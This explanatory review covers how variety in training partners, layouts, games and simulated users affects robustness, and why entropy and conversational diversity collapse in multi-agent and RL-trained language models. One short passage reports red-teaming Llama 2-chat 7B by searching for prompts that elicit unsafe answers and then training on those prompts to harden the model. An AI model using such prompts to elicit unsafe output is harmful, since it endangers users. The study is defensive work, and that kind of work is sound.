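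Conventions also formed in Overcooked despite the random kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some partners set off clockwise with an onion and others anticlockwise. At one spot in Counter Circuit, some walked left while others went for the nearest pot.

In the five standard kitchens, the combined method scored better on average with new partners than any method it was compared with, again without training in them. It also beat layout variety alone in 100 new generated kitchens, where the single-kitchen methods failed. In a study with 73 people, each person played once with each of six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens. The combined method earned the most reward in both kitchens, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. The comparison did not include E3T, which had beaten layout variety with people in the earlier study.

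Averaged over the five kitchens, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the partners' actions was 0.30, so the pool was about as diverse as Fictitious Co-Play's (0.31) and less diverse than CoMeDi's (0.43). The gain therefore seems to come from training the cooperator with these partners in many layouts, and perhaps from the way it learns.

The cooperator must also predict the next state of the kitchen from what it has seen and its own next action, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. Removing this task clearly lowered scores with new partners. When the task was included, the researchers could tell from the network's internal activity whether a partner came from early, middle or late in training, and the cooperator adjusted its behaviour accordingly. In one situation it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but walked to a fuller pot if the partner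 was a beginner, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The researchers caution that the network seems to track a partner's general skill more than its specific intentions, and that they don't fully understand why the prediction task helps.

The combined method trained six partners and the cooperator for 3 billion steps each, about seven times the total for a single policy trained on varied layouts. Jha and colleagues had found that such a policy was still improving with new partners after 3 billion steps, so longer training might narrow the gap.

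Varying the layout can prepare a policy for new partners, as it did in Dual Destination and, to a lesser extent, in Overcooked. But conventions can still form, because they can refer to something that every layout contains. "Red goes up" stops working when the squares move, but "go to the goal nearer the top" works in every foraging layout if both agents follow it. Other-Play had the same limitation in Hanabi, where agents still formed hint conventions that worked for any colour.

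### Searching for situations where a team fails

In competitive games, the regret an opponent causes can depend on the layout. Suppose opponent A causes a regret of 0.5 in each of two layouts, while opponent B causes 0.9 in the first and none in the second. A teacher that first picks the opponent with the highest average regret would choose A and miss the pair with the largest regret, which is B in the first layout. MAESTRO, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), therefore selects the layout and the opponent together.

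Developers can use the same idea to test a team after training. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces a search called MADRID and applies it to TiZero, a team of policies for Google Research Football. TiZero learned the eleven-a-side game in 45 days of training, largely through self-play, and outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin.

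MADRID looks for starting positions of the players and the ball from which TiZero does badly. Since the best possible play is unknown, it compares TiZero with 51 reference policies: 48 saved copies from TiZero's own training and three simple built-in bots. For a starting position $\theta$ and a reference policy $\pi_R$, the estimated regret is

$$V^\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V^\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

where $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $V^\theta(\pi_A,\pi_B)$ is 1 if $\pi_A$ scores first, −1 if $\pi_B$ does, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps. If the reference policy scores against TiZero in three of four attempts and TiZero playing itself produces no goals, the estimate is 0.75.

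The search uses MAP-Elites to keep its findings varied. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and stores the worst position found for each cell and reference policy, which makes 8,160 entries. It creates new positions by slightly shifting the players and the ball in stored ones.

TiZero did better than the reference policies from random starting positions. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a player walking with the ball could get past three of them.

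These percentages describe positions chosen because TiZero fails there, so they don't show how often it would fail in a normal match. Some of the estimated regret is probably luck, because the search keeps the highest of many estimates, each based on only four attempts. The offside passes and own goals are more informative, because they are specific mistakes that can't be seen in the average result. MADRID can also miss a weakness that none of its reference policies can exploit. The attack on KataGo required training a new opponent, but it could discover a strategy that no existing program used.

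Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on these positions to future work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* reports that a related approach worked for a language model, Llama 2-chat 7B. The researchers searched for varied prompts that led the model to give unsafe answers. After they trained the model further on data from this search, it was much less vulnerable when they ran the search again.

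### Generating new games

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write whole new games for other language models to learn from, whereas a level generator changes the details of one game. The process started with noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. For each new game, GPT-5 wrote the rules and then the code, while fixed code handled rewards and hidden information. A model from a different family wrote its own version from the same rules, and the system rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different results.

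This produced 26 new games. With the three originals and their variations, there were 336 versions. Of these, 173 changed only how the game looked in text, and the others changed the rules or the size of the game. The median rule change altered the result in 63% of otherwise identical games.

The models first learned from recorded games in which a larger model played itself and then trained in self-play. With the number of recorded games held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 13 reasoning tests from 59.1 to 63.5. Most of the improvement came from the first increases in the number of families, and the largest came from the increase from 4 to 8.

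Self-play also remained informative for longer on the larger set of games, where draws stayed at 15% or below. On the three original games, draws rose to between 25% and 31% by the end of training as the models learned to stop each other from winning.

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 54 versions of the games that it had not trained on. Unlike reasoning tests, this measures robustness to changed rules. The table shows how many best-of-three series Qwen3-4B won against another small model.

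| Training games | After learning from recorded games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three original games | 26.7% | 33.5% |
| Full set of games | 39.7% | 42.5% |

The model trained on the full set was already ahead by 13 percentage points before self-play, and its lead shrank to 9 points afterwards. The test also favoured this model, because most of the 54 versions came from families of games that only it had trained on. The test shows that training on many games helps with new variations of those games, but not that it would help with an entirely different kind of game.

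## Populations of language-model agents

A company's thousand customer-service agents may all run on one language model, with the same weights but different instructions and roles. Agents from different companies also have much in common, because developers train their models on overlapping text and use similar reward methods to make them helpful. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that interaction between such agents can amplify the habits they share instead of adding variety.

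Researchers use the word "collapse" for several things that happen to these agents. Reinforcement learning can narrow the choices of a single model. An agent can overfit to the simulated user it trained with. Conversations between agents can converge even when the agents are not being trained. These processes have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Entropy loss during reinforcement learning

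A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word, so it is a policy whose actions are tokens. To improve a model at maths, developers often let it write several solutions to a problem, check the final answers with a program and reinforce the solutions that were correct. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked the policy entropy $H$, the average randomness of the next token, in many such training runs. Unless the developers took steps to preserve it, entropy fell sharply early in training and performance then levelled off. The test score $R$ followed the curve

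$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. When entropy reaches zero, the score reaches its ceiling of $b-a$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, for example, a model that starts at $H = 1$ has a score of 0.26 and can reach at most 0.60. It has made 94% of that gain by the time $H$ has fallen to 0.1, so more training of the same kind would add very little.

The cause resembles the loss of variety in a single learner under the replicator equation. Let $z(v)$ be the model's score for token $v$ before the softmax. A small update $\Delta z$ changes the entropy by about

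$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big)$$

Entropy therefore falls when training raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Raising the likely token's score by 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.325 to about 0.305, while raising the rare token's score by the same amount increases the entropy to about 0.345. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

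*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop, in which a model that explores less finds fewer new successes and so reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours. The loop is not inevitable, because entropy rises if the correct answers are ones the model rarely gives (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025).

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrict updates to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe*, the documentation of a training library, this improved on GRPO, a standard method, by an average of 2.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% for one with 32 billion. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of entropy mainly to tokens in better-than-average answers and changes their weight in training. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving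 Perspective* (2026) treats an update differently depending on whether the token was already likely and whether its probability is rising or falling.

Developers can also change the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose tokens more randomly as it increases. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) cites a theorem that, for a basic learning algorithm, sampling the training answers at a temperature above 1 gives a relative increase in entropy, and sampling below 1 gives a relative decrease. But *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that too much randomness obscures the learning signal, and that a common remedy for entropy loss did not prevent performance from stalling later.

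### Why total entropy can mislead

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the curve. Yu, Li and Wu trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods and found that the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a standard maths test. Clip-Cov gave the smaller model one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy. With the larger model, Clip-Cov's accuracy on the maths test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps late in training. Each combination of method and model had only one training run, so the rankings are uncertain.

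Their explanation is that total entropy mixes useful and useless variety. If $Y$ is a complete answer, $R$ now records whether it is correct (1) or not (0), and $p$ is the probability that it is correct, then

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y\mid R=1) + (1-p)\,H(Y\mid R=0)$$

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, always by the same method, and otherwise makes one of eight equally likely mistakes. Its entropy is about 1.73. A model that always succeeds and uses two methods equally often has an entropy of only 0.69, but it can use the other method if one stops working.

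In all 12 trained models, average token entropy was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones, so removing much of the entropy that training removes may do no harm. But the effective number of distinct correct methods also fell in every trained model for which Yu, Li and Wu could report it. Models that kept more methods tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, although the researchers call this link exploratory.

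The number of attempts can also change which training method looks best. Among the larger models, the one trained with DAPO had the highest single-answer accuracy on the standard test, at 77.2%. With 64 attempts per problem, it found a correct answer to 92.6% of the problems, while two other models reached 94.0% and 94.8%. A developer who can check answers after conditions change might prefer one of those two.

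Entropy can also stay high while an agent stops responding to its situation. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues found that agents trained over several turns can fall back on reasoning templates that vary from one attempt to the next but hardly depend on the input. They call this *template collapse*. Entropy doesn't detect this failure because it measures variety for one input at a time.

### Reasoning and the choice of moves

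Reasoning before an answer can also narrow a model's choices, even without reinforcement learning. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) tested this in noughts and crosses and three variants, for which a computer can calculate every optimal move. On a board with three equally good moves, a player can choose each with equal probability and still be perfectly accurate, which gives an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

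Sha and colleagues sampled eight moves from each version of Qwen3-8B on 200 boards per game. Reasoning lowered the entropy of the moves in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model was almost deterministic with or without it. Accuracy improved substantially only in ordinary noughts and crosses. They suggest that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and strengthens it as it writes out reasons.

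They also trained the model to imitate optimal play. When the training data gave one optimal move per board, the model became more accurate but almost always repeated a single move, especially when it reasoned first. When the data listed every optimal move, the reasoning model was about as accurate on its training boards and varied its moves considerably more. At least part of the loss of variety therefore came from examples that left out other optimal moves.

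### Overfitting to a simulated user

Developers often train conversational agents with a second language model that simulates the user, because training with people is slow and expensive. The agent can then learn the simulator's habits, much as self-play agents in Overcooked learned the habits of their partners.

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. If the simulator would choose one of two words 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, it would choose that word about 98% of the time at 0.1.

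The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training, and earned them sooner. It kept doing well in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, but with GPT-4.1 its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied user earned less in training, but its performance with GPT-4.1 stayed stable or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent. The experiment compared only two temperatures, and GPT-4.1 was the only unfamiliar user.

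Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, call the underlying problem *simulator collapse*, in which the simulator keeps to a few typical responses and the agent learns narrow strategies that exploit them. The researchers tested two remedies on three benchmarks. Having the simulator write out a distribution of possible responses and sample from it raised success with simulators not used in training by up to 9% over training with a single simulator. Training the agent with a population of simulators that also keep learning raised it by up to 14%. A study with people found a similar improvement.

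A simulator can also be unrealistic. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users. Some simulators were ordinary language models told to play a user, and others had trained on messages people had sent to chatbots. The table shows how often each assistant beat the original, untrained version on tasks from real conversations.

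| Simulated user during training | Win rate over the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Model told to play a user | 55.4% |
| Same, with real opening messages | 59.9% |
| Model told to play users with varied personalities | 61.3% |
| Same, with a larger and newer model | 63.3% |
| Model trained on people's messages | 68.4% |
| Same, with a larger model | 75.0% |

In a separate study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the simplest simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the original, so training had made no measurable difference. The assistant trained with the simulator based on people's messages won 58.1%. It also did well with role-playing simulators it hadn't been trained with, whereas assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the simulator based on people's messages.

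Varied personalities helped, but not as much as data from people. Messages from people are more realistic and more varied, so the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of realism from that of variety. Carroll and colleagues had similar difficulty explaining why practice with imitations of people helped in Overcooked.

Standard simulators can also make an agent look better than it is. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real users and in 82% to 84% when leading language models played the users. The team trained its own simulator on human conversations and on 13 awkward behaviours, such as changing the requirements partway through. Agents trained with this simulator did better with all nine unfamiliar simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user.

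*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* similarly reports that training with varied simulated personalities raised success with difficult, unfamiliar users by 17%. In these studies, variety during training improved zero-shot robustness to a new co-player, but the studies don't show that it would help if the company's rules changed.

### Convergence in conversation without training

Agents can also become repetitive while their weights stay fixed. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested 10 models in 73 conditions. In the basic setup, three copies of a model talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or outside information. The researchers turned each block of ten rounds into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine distance. This distance is 0 for embeddings that point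 in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones.

The vocabulary kept growing, but the conversations stayed close to where they had started. The average distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.19. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely. The variety of meanings within a block, measured with a version of the Vendi Score, fell over time by only about 0.02. The evidence that the conversations stayed near their starting points is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became much narrower.

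For one model, Phi-4, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary by about 36. But its conversations moved less from their starting point (a distance of 0.02, down from 0.15), and the average distance between separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. A likely reason is that text at such a high temperature is close to a random mixture of words, and large random mixtures resemble one another. The effect was not steady across the temperatures in between, so this doesn't show that a moderate increase is harmful. In the *LOGIGEN* experiment, a temperature of 1.0 gave the agent useful variety because the simulated user's replies still made sense.

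None of the 13 interventions reliably restored diversity. They included new personas, more agents, models from different families, weaker safety training and random disturbances every 30 rounds. Reinforcement learning for diversity made conversations differ more from one another, but only because each one degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. This is another case of a diversity measure improving without useful variety. Most conditions had just three runs per model, and Kong and colleagues applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so they could have missed modest benefits.

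A single model that repeatedly received its own output showed a similar pattern, so convergence doesn't require other agents. Nor is it evidence that selection removes variety, because no agent was copied or removed and no weights changed. Kong and colleagues suspect that each new passage builds on the conversation so far and strengthens its dominant themes. If so, clearing the conversation would remove the accumulated themes, whereas behaviour that training has removed from the weights is harder to restore. New conversations might still resemble one another, as the separate runs did.

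### The structure of a group

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, attribute convergence mainly to how agents interact. They had groups of agents discuss research ideas and produce more than 10,000 proposals on 20 topics. Proposals from groups playing junior researchers had a Vendi Score, a measure of diversity, of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. The experts' proposals scored somewhat higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

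Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces the variety of ideas when it comes with a hierarchy. When all agents in a group had equal standing, those playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than those playing juniors.

Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the Vendi Score only from about 3.1 to 3.3, calculated from the published ratios of score to group size. But each discussion still produced one proposal, so there was no strong reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

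The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues show that structure affects how varied a group's proposals are when the group has a topic and a task. Kong and colleagues show, using a single model, that convergence can occur without a group. Chen and colleagues also found that ideas within a discussion spread out over time around a stable centre, even when the final proposals from separate discussions were alike. A developer who wants varied proposals may therefore do better to run several separate groups than to enlarge one.

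People can supply some of the missing variety. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) followed 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people set up and guide. Over several weeks, individual agents' posts became less varied and different agents' posts became slightly more alike, but a minority of agents stayed distinctive. Interviews and a survey suggested that the owners of the distinctive agents gave them unusual material and changed it when the posts became repetitive. The study was observational and included interviews with only 11 owners, so it can't show that these habits kept the agents distinctive.

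### Teams built from several vendors' models

Combining models from several companies may not prevent shared failures. Wenger and Kenett found that the outputs of different language models resemble each other far more than people's responses do, and Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern across more than 70 models (both cited by Lai and colleagues). In experiments by Kong and colleagues, mixing model families did not reliably restore diversity.

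Two models can word their correct answers alike and still fail on different questions. To measure shared errors, a developer needs to test the models on questions with known answers and count how often they are wrong together. Suppose three models each get 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, any two are both wrong on 4% of the questions, and a majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. If the models behave identically on half the questions and independently on the rest, any two are both wrong on 12%, which is a correlation of 0.5, and the vote is wrong on 15.2%. Voting then lowers the error rate by half as much as it would if the errors were independent.

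Models whose errors have a low correlation in ordinary use can still all fail at once when a rare change occurs, as in the earlier example of ten agents. A developer therefore also needs to measure shared errors under changed conditions. Using models from separate vendors still gives some protection against a fault that affects only one company's model, such as a bad update.

### Evidence from real changes in conditions

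The simulator studies provide the most direct evidence of harm because they measure how well agents do with unfamiliar users, including people. The evidence for the other kinds of collapse is less direct. Yu, Li and Wu tested models on new maths problems, but the rules of mathematics stayed the same. Kong and colleagues measured the meaning of conversations that had no task, so there was no task performance that could decline. The Moltbook study measured the novelty of posts, not whether agents coped with a change.

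*AdaExploreBench* changed a rule without notice, and most of the models it tested then performed worse, but it did not compare narrow groups of agents with varied ones. A direct test would start with a narrow group and a varied group that perform equally well, then change a rule for both. Both groups would need the same number of attempts after the change, because extra attempts can help even when they add no new strategies.
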